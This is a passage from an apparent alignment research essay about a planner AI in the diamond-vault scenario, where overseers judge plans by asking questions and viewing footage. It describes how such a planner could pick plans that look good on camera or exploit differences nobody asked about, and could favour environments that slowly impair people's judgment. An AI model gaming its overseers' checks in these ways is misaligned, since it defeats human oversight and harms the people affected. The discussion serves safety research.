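A perfect judge of ambiguity would stop the dust in the floor but not the diamond in concrete, because "yes" is unambiguously the correct answer in the second case. Overseers can add a question about whether the owner can take the diamond out. Each new question removes some bad plans, but the planner can still choose among outcomes that differ only in ways nobody asked about. If one of these differences makes a plan easier to carry out or its footage more attractive, the search will tend to select that plan.

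The questions overseers could ask also miss some harms, such as subtle manipulation and environments that slowly impair people's judgment. Christiano and colleagues would limit the damage partly by keeping people in conditions like those they are adapted to. An AI might isolate them from some kinds of change, or agree with other AIs to change things slowly. The familiarity test would then restrict the world instead of the questions. Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough to spot dangerous new conditions, because an unsuitable atmosphere, unlike a manipulator, isn't designed to fool anyone. That is reasonable for changes that nobody selected, but a planner that chooses among many possible environments by how satisfied people in them appear could favor one that harms their judgment, even if nobody intends it.
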